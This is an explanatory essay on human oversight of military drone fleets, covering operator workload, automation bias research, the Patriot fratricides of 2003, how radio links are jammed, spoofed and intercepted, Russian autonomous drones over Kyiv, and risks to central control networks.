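RUSI's guest commentary *One Operator, Many Platforms* argues that one-to-many control "makes mass truly usable" by getting round the limits of human attention, but attention is only one of the limits. Crews still have to transport, arm, charge and repair the machines. If every five robots need one technician, a fleet of 1,000 needs 200 technicians, whether it has 167 operators or 91. A separate RUSI report found that drones are unlikely to reduce the need for military personnel (Forces News' *Drones are unlikely to reduce the need for military personnel*).

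### A trial that would settle the question

A convincing trial would give the same soldiers 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 physical robots in random order, on missions of similar difficulty. The soldiers would have ordinary training and would not have helped build the system. Real vehicles, decoys and people playing civilians would replace the printed codes, and the weapons would be simulated. A separate team would jam the links without warning, so that many robots needed help at once.

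The organisers would record how long each robot waited and whether the operator had noticed its problem. They would also count the targets found, the wrong targets chosen and everyone who helped to keep the robots running. Workload would be a secondary measure, since a calm operator may have missed something. Before the trial, the organisers would set a minimum standard for the mission. The fan-out would be the size of the largest fleet that met it.

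The result would be more useful alongside two other tests. Having two operators share the 100 robots would show how much a second person adds. Having nobody intervene after launch would show whether the operator was needed at all. If the robots did equally well alone, the operator would have made no practical difference on that mission, however manageable the workload.

Mistakes about targets would need the most testing, because they may be rare. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one choice in 100 is wrong, an operator would have to make about 300 choices without error, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The organisers would need that many choices for each fleet size, and more if any were wrong. The Pentagon's Orchestrator challenge could supply some of this evidence if the published results include the waits, the failures and the largest number of robots one person launched.

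## What human approval is worth under heavy workload

A person who must approve every strike offers little protection without time to look at the target. Suppose one operator supervises 100 robots, and each raises one strike decision every ten minutes. The operator then has

600 ÷ 100 = 6 seconds

for each decision. In that time the operator must find the right picture, identify the vehicle, look for bystanders and friendly troops, and answer. This leaves no time for a robot stuck in a ditch or a call from the commander.

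A slower check means a smaller fleet. The last column assumes that operators keep half their time free, as Whetten and colleagues' simulation favoured.

| Time to check one target | Largest fleet, working without a pause | Largest fleet, busy half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 100 | 50 |
| 30 seconds | 20 | 10 |
| 1 minute | 10 | 5 |
| 2 minutes | 5 | 2 |

People can switch quickly between tasks but solve only one complex problem at a time, so requests queue, as Nehme and Cummings (2007) explain in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*. If a check takes 30 seconds and a request arrives every six, 80 of the first 100 requests are still waiting after ten minutes. The operator must either let requests lapse or check them less carefully.

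According to Just Security, the Pentagon said in a sworn declaration that the Maven Smart System, the US military's AI-assisted targeting software, helped deliver more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the 2026 war with Iran, or one target every 173 seconds. The reporter Katrina Manson, cited by GZERO Media (2026), says language models raised the number of targets Maven could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000, or one every 17 seconds. Processing a target is not the same as approving a strike, and many people presumably shared the work. Even so, Manson thinks the ability to cross-check is eroding.

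### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. The best recent military evidence on it is fairly reassuring. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to judge from the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, labelled as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 people of similar age and education who had done the same task in 2022.

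In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of all trials, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. In trials where the AI was wrong, the rates were about 8 and 18 percent after adjusting for differences between the groups. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, while the public barely distinguished between tested and untested advisers.

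Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials, but this probably overstates their distrust. The number of trials is close to the number expected if every easy round with AI advice were included, so the figure may count cadets as rejecting advice when they had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues found far more deference in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). In each of 12 rounds, people saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, each marked enemy or civilian. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and they had to recall the mark. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and they answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile.

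| | Laboratory experiment | Online experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Accuracy before the robot's advice | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

Participants had no time limit and the robot had warned them that it could be wrong, but they would still have done better to ignore the robot. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not resemble real military target identification, and the participants were not soldiers.

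The two studies differ in their participants and in what they could check. A cadet could look at the wing again, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory. An operator with a blurred still from a jammed drone is closer to the position of Holbrook's participants, and rank or training can't restore the missing detail.

Time pressure can make people worse at using AI advice. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a pathology experiment with 28 participants, a measure of reliance on AI advice rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under time pressure. More reliance is not always a mistake, but *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) found that people in a hurry made worse use of both good and bad advice, and their accuracy fell. High stakes do not necessarily protect against over-reliance either. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people took longer over decisions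 that mattered more, yet tended to defer to wrong advice more often.

Having the software explain its choice may not make human approval more reliable. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased reliance mostly on predictions that were wrong, and people's accuracy hardly changed.

Asking people to judge first seems more promising. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* found that people who had already formed a view were sceptical of AI advice that contradicted it. Kahn's and Holbrook's participants also answered first. But an operator approving a strike usually sees the software's proposal first, perhaps with a box already drawn around the truck, so bias could be stronger in the field. A bill before the US House of Representatives would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according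 to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The rule is sensible, but consulting a second source also takes time.

### Vigilance and lost awareness

People also miss things when they have too little to do. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people spend two hours watching a pointer move round a dial in small steps and report the rare times it jumped two steps at once. They missed about 15 percent of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that.

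The Pentagon has long known about this problem. Its AI chief, Stanley (2026), told Congress that watching drone video was an ideal task for AI because the work is repetitive and people get tired. But someone still has to watch for the AI's mistakes, which may be rarer than the objects analysts used to look for.

An operator who has stopped following events can't judge a proposal well, even when an alarm sounds. The pilots in Xu and colleagues' study knew less about each drone when the fleet grew from five to 15. In battle, operators can lose track of events even without a large fleet. On 22 December 2024, the US cruiser *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at two American F/A-18 jets over the Red Sea within about a minute. One missile hit, and the crew ejected. According to Marine Corps Times (2025), the ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

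A person made the decision to fire, with other people in the room. Investigators found that the decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent", that the captain had low situational awareness, and that the crew relied too much on the ship's technology, Breaking Defense (2025) reported. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also blames poor joint training and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that others aboard did not challenge the mistake firmly enough.

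People can also overrule a machine that is right. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this identification under extreme stress.

### Veto windows

One version of Cummings and Mitchell's software gave the operator 30 seconds to veto a strike. This may differ little from requiring approval when the operator has only one proposal to consider. The difference is large when there are many, because any strike the operator doesn't review in time goes ahead, whereas it would lapse if approval were required.

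Suppose, as an invented example, that one operator has ten minutes to review 100 proposed strikes, five of them on the wrong target. A 30-second check catches four in five wrong targets, a six-second glance catches one in five, and neither rejects a right target. If the operator glances at all 100, about four wrong strikes go ahead. If the operator instead checks a random 20 for 30 seconds each, the result depends on the rule for the other 80. About four wrong strikes go ahead if unchecked strikes are approved by default. Usually none do if unchecked strikes are held, but most of the strikes on right targets are then held too.

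| Rule | Strikes on right targets | Strikes on wrong targets |
|---|---|---|
| No human check | 95 | 5 |
| One operator must approve, and glances at all 100 | 95 | 4 |
| One operator can veto, and checks 20 properly | 95 | 4.2 |
| One operator must approve, checks 20 properly and lets the rest lapse | 19 | 0.2 |
| Ten operators must approve, and check all 100 properly | 95 | 1 |

The lone operator with a veto prevents fewer than one mistake in five. Requiring approval almost eliminates mistakes if the operator refuses to hurry, but it also prevents 76 good strikes. Commanders will press the operator to go faster, and the results will then move towards those in the second row.

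Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people judged harmful inaction less severely than harmful action, even when the results were equal. An operator may therefore feel less responsible for failing to stop a strike than for approving one. Their own experiment could not measure failures to step in, so it provides little evidence about vetoes.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each launch. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected there would have been hostile, but Patriot operates in lower airspace, where many aircraft are friendly.

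Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot from the late 1970s. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use automatic mode. Crews used that mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and the Army came to have great confidence in it, despite reports of near misses on friendly aircraft. The Army then cut crew training and experience. Hawley set out the dangers in a 1992 paper, and an Army investigator later told him the paper had predicted everything that happened in 2003.

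Late on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. Their equipment sent a coded friend-or-foe query and received no reply. They fired, killing the jet's pilot and navigator.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains how the mistake happened. The software's description of an anti-radiation missile covered types from around the world, so it was broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. The aircraft's friend-or-foe transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler identification signal. Its main communications equipment was still on its way from the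 United States, so the battery had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and no wide view of the air traffic.

The crew had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had given them little practice at recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. The US investigation found that they had followed the rules and were not negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

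Commanders then tried to add a human check by leaving the batteries in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. On 2 April radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing several batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the officer meant only to prepare, and had either forgotten or never known that the batteries would fire automatically.

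A missile launched at the false track found a US Navy F/A-18 with its own seeker and destroyed it. The jet was on a bombing run near Karbala. CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet* reported that the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was 30. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair, and doubts that the launch crew knew for certain what they had hit.

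In the Tornado case a person decided to fire, and in the second case a person gave an order without realising that it amounted to permission to fire. Neither person had good independent information about the target.

Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage or deaths, according to the Defense Science Board (2005). Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period. Patriot's two mistaken engagements amounted to about one for every 20,000 sorties, but they were 18 percent of the 11 engagements in Hawley's count. A crew told only that the system rarely misidentifies aircraft would not have guessed that nearly one launch in five would be a mistake. The Board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack but not skies full of friendly aircraft, and it called for more operator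 control.

Hawley calls a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew "a de facto fully automated system". He says the formal requirement for human control often meant little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station". He wants crews to learn from experience when the system fails, and to practise on difficult and ambiguous cases instead of memorised drills. But he is no longer sure what training would be adequate, because people are so bad at supervising a machine that usually works. In 2017, tests that departed from the script still produced similar incidents.

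### Dropping approval or shrinking the fleet

One reading of this evidence is that approval has become a formality, so adopting autonomous weapons would only make existing practice explicit. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Openly removing the approver would at least stop armies from blaming an operator who never had a fair chance to catch the mistake. It would also make them test the software as the system that actually makes the decision.

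That argument works best for incoming missiles. Hawley accepts near-autonomous operation against a mass missile attack, where people could not keep up. The argument works less well for a drone hunting trucks. Even if an operator with six seconds adds almost nothing, one with a minute may still add something. People can also halt an operation after the first mistake. Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* points out that Patriot crews could physically disable the system to prevent more shootings. Nobody can do that to a distant drone that has lost its link.

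The other reading is that militaries should keep fleets small enough for people to exercise judgement over their use. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, agrees that present oversight can't work at machine speed, but wants governments to redesign it and decide now which judgements stay human. He notes that British targeting doctrine separates the legal question of whether forces could strike from the policy question of whether they should. A lawful strike may still split a coalition or turn a town against the army, and a classifier that recognises tanks doesn't assess those risks.

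The limit need not apply to every robot. The operator's workload depends on how often strikes need a decision, so an army could have 100 robots scouting and allow only ten to propose strikes at once. One approval could also cover a whole convoy if the operator can see all of it. With the limit, an army would need more operators or have to make fewer attacks. One US Air Force general says cognitive load is already "literally overwhelming" operators (Trevithick, in *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, 2026).

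### Measuring what approval adds

An experiment could do much to decide between these readings. Trained operators would judge the same set of recorded targets with 6, 15, 30 and 60 seconds for each, sometimes having to approve a target and sometimes able only to veto it. The organisers would know the right answers and compare the operators' accuracy with that of the software alone.

Two error rates matter. If the software is wrong in a share *p* of its proposals, and the operator catches a share *c* of those mistakes, approval prevents *p* × *c* wrong strikes per proposal. If the operator also rejects a share *f* of correct proposals, approval costs (1 − *p*) × *f* good strikes. With *p* at 5 percent, *c* at 20 percent and *f* at 2 percent, 100 proposals give

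100 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 1 wrong strike prevented, and

100 × 0.95 × 0.02 = 1.9 good strikes lost.

Ignoring any harm from delay, approval is then worthwhile if a wrong strike is at least about twice as bad as losing a good one. If the software improves until *p* is 1 percent, a wrong strike must be about ten times as bad. Many people would still accept that trade when the mistake would kill a family. But *c* may fall as the software improves, because people tend to check a consistently accurate machine less.

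If operators catch few mistakes with six seconds per decision but most of them with 30, armies should slow the decisions down or add people. If they catch few even with 60 seconds, approval in that form adds little, and armies shouldn't use the weapon for that task unless the software is good enough alone. Some lawyers would require human judgement regardless of how well the operators or the software performed.

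As in a fan-out trial, the test takes longer when mistakes are rare. If one proposal in 100 is wrong, the organisers need about 10,000 decisions to observe 100 mistakes. That takes 17 hours of operator time at six seconds per decision and 167 hours at a minute. The organisers could plant extra mistakes, but operators who expect them will be more alert than they would be in the field. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) suggests deliberately impairing the AI during long exercises and recording whether command staff notice.

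Armies could also learn from records of how long each approval took and how often operators refused. A refusal rate near zero could mean excellent software or inattentive operators, so investigators would need to check a sample of the targets independently. Such records might settle disputes about past wars. Early reports said Israeli officers had only seconds to review targets proposed by Lavender, a system used in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the results reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

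## How radio links to robots are jammed, spoofed and intercepted

An operator can judge a target only while pictures and commands get through. News reports often use "hacking" for any interference with a drone, which includes four different attacks. A defence that stops one may do nothing against another.

| Attack | What the attacker does | What the attacker needs | What encryption does |
|---|---|---|---|
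| Jamming | Drowns the signal in noise | Enough power at the receiver, on the right frequencies | Nothing |
| Spoofing of satellite navigation | Sends false signals so that the robot miscalculates its position | A believable imitation, stronger than the real signals | Stops invented signals, but not always delayed copies of real ones |
| Interception | Receives the video or commands | A suitable receiver within range | Hides the content, but not the fact that someone is transmitting |
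| Takeover | Sends commands that the robot obeys | The command format, plus the secret key or a flaw in the software if the robot checks who is sending | Usually stops it, if the robot also checks the sender |

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the secret key can read it. It doesn't stop jamming, because a jammer only has to keep the receiver from picking up the message. Encryption alone also doesn't prove who sent a command, so the sender adds a short code calculated from the message and the key, and the robot checks the code before it obeys. The robot also has to reject copies of earlier messages, or an attacker could record a genuine order to return and play it back on the next mission.

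Spoofing can change a drone's course without sending it a command. A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites, and an error of a millionth of a second corresponds to about 300 metres. If false signals shift the calculated position east of the planned route, the autopilot turns west. The attacker can't see through the drone's camera or fire its weapon. Civilian signals can be forged because their format is public. Armed forces encrypt their own signals, which prevents forgery, but a delayed copy of a genuine signal could still shift the calculated position.

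Interception is harder to notice than the other attacks on a radio link, because the drone flies as usual. Even if the enemy can't decrypt the signal, it may use direction finders to locate the transmitter and the crew beside it. Fibre-optic drones don't use radio, but the price of a 50-kilometre spool of fibre has risen from about $300 to $2,500, according to The Kyiv Independent.

### Why a nearby jammer wins

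Since a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance, the jammer's strength relative to the controller's at the robot's antenna is

(jammer power ÷ controller power) × (controller distance ÷ jammer distance)².

If both have the same power and similar antennas, a jammer 500 metres from the robot easily beats a controller 5 kilometres away:

(5,000 ÷ 500)² = 100.

| Distance from jammer to robot | Jammer's strength relative to a controller 5 km away |
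|---|---|
| 5 km | 1 |
| 1 km | 25 |
| 500 m | 100 |
| 100 m | 2,500 |

A jammer mounted on the target has its greatest advantage in the last seconds of the attack, which terminal guidance is meant to cover.

Jamming depends on how strong the jammer and the wanted signal are at the receiver, which is on the drone for commands and with the crew for video. Suppose the drone is 5 kilometres from the crew, and a jammer 500 metres beyond it has 50 times the power of either the drone's transmitter or the controller. The jammer reaches the crew 50 × (5 ÷ 5.5)² ≈ 41 times as strongly as the video does, and it reaches the drone 5,000 times as strongly as the commands do. The first ratio exceeds the processing gain of about 4 worked out earlier for video, but the second is below the gain of about 9,000 for commands, so the pilot loses the picture but may still be able to order the drone home.

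Satellite navigation is much easier to jam. The satellites are about 20,000 kilometres away, so the signal from a jammer of equal effective power 20 kilometres away is a million times as strong when it reaches the receiver. Jam-resistant antennas offset some of this advantage.

Jammers are also getting quicker at finding signals to block. In 2018 Bob Work, a former senior Pentagon official, told C4ISRNET reporter Atherton that people would be unable to keep up with systems that constantly scan the spectrum and jam what they find. He expected machines to fight machines over the spectrum. This is a good reason to let software choose a radio's frequency, but it is irrelevant to whether software should choose a target.

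### Intercepted video in 2009 and a lost drone in 2011

In December 2009 The Wall Street Journal revealed that militants in Iraq and Afghanistan had been watching video from American drones. Shiite fighters in Iraq had used SkyGrabber, a program that cost as little as $25.95. Its Russian developers said they had made it to capture music, photos and video that others were downloading from the internet, according to AFP's *US fixed drones hacked by Iraqi insurgents* (2009). The military had discovered the problem only in December 2008, when it captured a militant whose laptop contained drone footage, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Iraqi Militants Tap Into UAV Video Feeds Using $25.95 COTS Software* (2009).

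The intercepted drone footage could show militants which buildings and roads the Americans were watching. But a senior defence official said there was no evidence that they had jammed the drones or taken control of them, according to HeraldNet's *Insurgents intercepted drone spy videos, Pentagon says*. The Christian Science Monitor's *Predator drone download by Iraqi insurgents wasn't 'hacking'* said the term "hacking" was wrong because the militants had only received an unencrypted signal.

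Encryption would have stopped this attack. American officials had known about the open link since the Bosnian campaign in the 1990s but assumed that local enemies wouldn't know how to exploit it. Senior officers dismissed the risk again in 2004, according to *Pentagon plays down security breach with US drones* (De Luce, 2009). Adding encryption was also awkward because the system was already ten years old and several parts of it needed upgrading.

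The second case is much less certain. In December 2011 Iran displayed an American RQ-170, a stealth surveillance drone, that looked almost undamaged. An Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor that Iran had jammed the control link, which made the drone switch to autopilot, and had then fed it false satellite positions so that it landed in Iran as if it were at its base in Afghanistan. He said a small error in altitude had damaged the underside, which Iran had covered up for the cameras. American officials blamed the loss on a malfunction.

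The engineer's method is possible in principle. In June 2012, researchers from the University of Texas at Austin used false satellite signals to make a small helicopter drone dive during a test in New Mexico. But their drone relied on unencrypted civilian signals. A military aircraft would normally use encrypted signals and carry motion sensors that might have revealed the false position, and Iran would have had to defeat or confuse both. The drone's good condition makes an uncontrolled crash from high altitude unlikely, but the autopilot may have brought it down gently after a fault. Neither government has published the flight data that could show what happened, so the RQ-170 is poor evidence that enemies can steer advanced military drones by spoofing.

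### Losses to jamming in Ukraine

Ukraine provides far more evidence, though most of it doesn't separate jamming from other causes. RUSI estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, and in early 2025 that 60 to 80 percent of its FPV drones failed to reach their targets. Bad weather, faulty parts, pilots' mistakes and enemy fire also caused some of those failures.

Ukraine reports some Russian Shahed-type attack drones and decoys as "lost" to electronic warfare, meaning that they didn't reach their intended targets. The share reported as lost rose to 45 percent over October and November 2024, according to an Institute for the Study of War analysis covered in Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%* (2024). The figure probably overstates the effect of jamming on armed drones, because a decoy may have no target and can run out of fuel.

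Even if jamming does divert 45 percent of drones, guns and missiles still have to deal with the rest. Russia launched 110 drones on the night of 1 December 2024, and at that rate about 60 would have been left.

### Autonomous drones over Kyiv

By late 2026, the contest over Kyiv had moved from satellite navigation to radio control, and then to drones that need neither. Much of the public account comes from Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist known as Flash who advises Ukraine's president on defence technology.

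Ukraine first built jammers around the capital to stop drones from finding their targets by satellite, Beskrestnov wrote on 3 December, in a post that Ukrinform's Japanese service reported. Russia responded by having people steer the drones. In January 2026 it began fitting Starlink satellite terminals to drones in large numbers, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2026). SpaceX, the private company that runs Starlink, blocked Russian users on 1 February, which cut off this control link without any jamming. The institute found that the block was already weakening Russian attacks on supply lines.

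Russian engineers then turned to mesh radios, which pass a signal from one drone to the next. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) describes chains that begin at ground stations near the front or along the borders with Russia and Belarus. Each radio can connect to several others, so the loss of one drone needn't break the chain. On 29 September Russia released video of a Geran-5, a jet-powered attack drone, striking the Inkom business centre in Kyiv. Beskrestnov said that a second drone had circled nearly three kilometres above, relaying the signal and filming the attack.

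That relay made the attacking drone harder to jam because it was much closer to the drone than the controller was. Even a distant jammer has an enormous advantage over a controller hundreds of kilometres away. But if the relay is three kilometres above the drone, a jammer of equal power has to be within three kilometres of the drone just to match the relay's signal.

Beskrestnov called the first period of radio-controlled attacks a month of hell, in which drones hit bridges, warehouses, petrol stations and businesses. Ukraine hurriedly added a second layer of jamming, against the radio links. Drones that lost their signal circled over Kyiv and its suburbs searching for it, which gave air defence crews more time to shoot them down.

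Twenty-nine jet-powered drones attacked Kyiv and its suburbs in daylight on 2 December. They killed nine people, injured at least 47 and damaged four apartment buildings, the National Opera House and the German Embassy, according to NV's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026). Beskrestnov said that the two layers had blocked satellite navigation and radio control, but that drones with autonomous guidance were still getting through. He wrote that Kyiv was being shelled "practically 'at random'", as translated in UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*.

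The next day he named the Susanin navigation system as the latest Russian answer to jamming. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Geran-5 K5-K and Russia’s Bet on Susanin Jamming-Resistant Navigation*, explains that a downward-facing camera photographs the ground and a small computer compares the pictures with stored images of the route. Between matches, motion sensors estimate how far the drone has travelled. Jamming can't affect the comparison, but fog and darkness can, and the system has little to match over water, snow or steppe. New buildings or floods can make the stored images outdated.

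Russian sources claim that Susanin is accurate to within a few metres, but the Ukrainian news outlet 24 Kanal reported that Beskrestnov called it imperfect and imprecise. If the drones of 2 December were using it, the scattered damage supports his assessment.

Physical evidence shows that the technology exists. Ukraine's military intelligence examined a Geran-5 variant fitted with a jam-resistant satellite antenna, a mesh modem and Susanin, so it can navigate by satellite, take commands by radio or rely on its camera. Another drone, with an experimental AI targeting system, killed three people when it exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which cites a New York Times investigation. Specialists also examined that drone's wreckage.

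None of this shows how autonomous the drones that struck Kyiv on 2 December were. Some may have missed while flying by camera towards coordinates that people had chosen, which would be autonomous navigation. Others may have picked out buildings or vehicles themselves, which would make them autonomous weapons. Beskrestnov's statement mentions both guidance and finding targets. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a study by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, separates the two more carefully. It states as fact that Russian weapons can navigate without satellites, lock on to targets automatically and keep homing after losing contact, but it attributes to Ukrainian intelligence the claim that some can search for and choose targets themselves.

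Scattered hits don't reliably distinguish these possibilities, because a drone that has lost navigation or been damaged by air defences can also come down in an unplanned place. The daylight attack does fit camera guidance, which works badly in the dark. Kryzhanivska's *Ukraine Drone Brief* (2026) cites the analyst Ivan Luzghin, who counted 60 to 65 jet-powered drones sent against Kyiv by day within 48 hours and argued that Russia was using the city to test and adjust its AI guidance. The timing makes this a reasonable inference, but Luzghin doesn't have access to Russia's plans.

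Beskrestnov has good access to information, but he is a single official explaining attacks as they happen, and some of his explanations have been guesses. In early October he suspected that Russia had hidden repeaters inside Kyiv, according to NV's *Hidden repeaters may enable online Shahed guidance over Kyiv* (2026), whereas his account of the Inkom strike ruled out Russian agents. He has not published how many drones each layer stopped, or how many got through under each kind of guidance. Computers recovered from the 2 December drones, together with a map of their flights, would be much stronger evidence.

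Jamming is also only one part of Kyiv's defence, so an autonomous drone that can ignore a jammer still has to survive interceptors. In another post covered by 24 Kanal, Beskrestnov said the jet-powered drones cross Ukraine at 5,000 to 8,000 metres, too high for most of the available anti-aircraft missiles, and descend sharply near the city. Effective missiles are scarce because Ukraine has to import them. On 6 December the commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said Ukraine was shooting down 80 percent of the jet-powered drones, according to Fenbert (2026), in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*. At that rate, about six of 29 would get through.

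The Kyiv case is useful but limited evidence for the argument that autonomy is a military necessity. It supports the premise that a capable enemy will attack control links and suggests that drones without links can still reach a large city. However, Russia made its strikes more precise in September by improving the link. Hitting a particular warehouse while sparing the apartments next door requires far more capable software than hitting an arbitrary target in the city.

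### What a person can control over a thin link

A jammed link may still carry a little data, and designers can plan for that. DARPA's CODE programme (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment) developed software for groups of drones in places where interference rules out ordinary remote control. Paul Scharre, who wrote *Army of None*, told Atherton that the programme's specifications required developers to assume no more than 50 kilobits per second back to a human commander. He compared this to a 1990s modem and thought it could carry a snapshot perhaps every other second.

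That is a hundredth of the 5 million bits per second that modest video needs. The message sizes below are rough, but they show what such a link can and can't carry.

| Message | Approximate size | Time at 50 kilobits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Order to approve, veto or return | 500 bits | 0.01 seconds |
| Position and condition of 100 drones | 20,000 bits | 0.4 seconds |
| Rough snapshot | 100,000 bits | 2 seconds |
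| Clearer still picture | 400,000 bits | 8 seconds |
| One second of video | 5,000,000 bits | 100 seconds |

The lower data rate also raises the processing gain from 4 to 400 in the same band, so a jammer just close enough to block the video would have to move to a tenth of that distance to block the low-rate link.

Nobody can fly a drone by hand this way, but a person can still approve targets. The link can deliver 450 of the clearer pictures an hour, while an operator who spends 30 seconds on each can judge only 120, so the operator is the bottleneck. An army with a link of 50 kilobits per second therefore can't cite jamming alone as a reason to stop having a person approve each target. It could fairly argue that one still picture is sometimes not enough to judge a target, particularly when the target is a person, whose behaviour may matter more than their appearance.

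Changing the decision afterwards is harder. The drone could send rough snapshots during its final approach, but each would be at least two seconds old when it arrived and at least four seconds old when the next one replaced it. At 100 kilometres an hour, the drone covers about 55 metres in two seconds and 110 metres in four. A child who runs into the road during the last hundred metres may not appear on the operator's screen until it is too late to turn the drone away.

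If ten drones share the link, each can send a rough snapshot only every 20 seconds. The operator can still choose their targets one at a time, but can't watch all ten attacks. To let a person call off each strike, a commander would have to stagger the strikes and lose some of the advantage of attacking with ten drones at once.

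## How a central control network can be hacked or fail

A jammer affects only the robots within its range, and only while it is transmitting. Someone who breaks into the network that directs the robots can do so from another continent, months before a battle, and may reach every robot at once. Unlike a jammer, an intruder might also be able to order a drone to attack, because the order would come from the real server with a valid authentication code.

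Central control makes the worst case of a break-in much worse, though it doesn't necessarily make a break-in more likely, since one server is easier to guard than 100 control stations. Suppose an enemy has a 1 percent chance of taking over each of 100 separately controlled drones. On average the enemy gets one drone. If the attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance of getting five or more is about 0.3 percent. Now suppose one server controls all 100 drones, and the enemy has a 1 percent chance of taking over the server. The enemy still gets one drone on average, but now has a 1 percent chance of getting the whole fleet.

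### The parts of a control network

People watch the robots and enter orders at operator stations. A server combines the robots' reports and assigns tasks. Accounts determine what each person or program may see and do. An update system delivers new software, maps and encryption keys. A provider, often a satellite company, carries messages over long distances.

| Part | If it stops working | If an intruder controls it |
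|---|---|---|
| Operator station | Its robots get no new orders until another station takes over | The intruder can watch the operator's screen, change what it shows or send orders in the operator's name |
| Server | Robots that wait for tasks stop | The whole fleet can receive false tasks |
| Accounts | Operators can't log in | Anything from reading a map to commanding every robot, depending on the account |
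| Software updates | Robots keep old software and its known flaws | Every robot that installs the update runs altered software, perhaps before launch |
| Satellite provider | Robots that depend on it fall silent | The intruder can silence robots at will, but can't forge orders if the robots check who sent them |

A lost connection is usually the easiest of these problems to notice, and designers can program a robot to respond to it, for example by returning home. False information is more dangerous because everything may seem to be working. If the server shows a drone one street away from its actual position, even a careful operator could approve a strike on the wrong house.

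A part whose loss stops the whole system is a single point of failure. Suppose each of the five parts works 99 percent of the time and the fleet needs all of them. If they fail independently, the fleet has full control for

0.99⁵ ≈ 95 percent

of the time, and lacks it for more than an hour a day. A second satellite provider, just as reliable and fully independent of the first, would cut the time without full control only from 4.9 to 4.0 percent, because the other four parts would still have no backup.

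### Malware at a drone base

In September 2011 the US Air Force found malware at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, where crews flew drones over Afghanistan and elsewhere. The infected computers were part of the ground control equipment, according to the news report *US Air Force calls drone fleet virus a 'nuisance'* (2011). The Air Force's statement, reprinted in Dark Reading's *Malware Did Not Affect U.S. Air Force Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operations* (2011), described these computers as stand-alone systems. The malware was on portable hard drives that crews were allowed to use to move information between systems. Isolating the computers from other networks didn't protect them, because people still had to carry files in.

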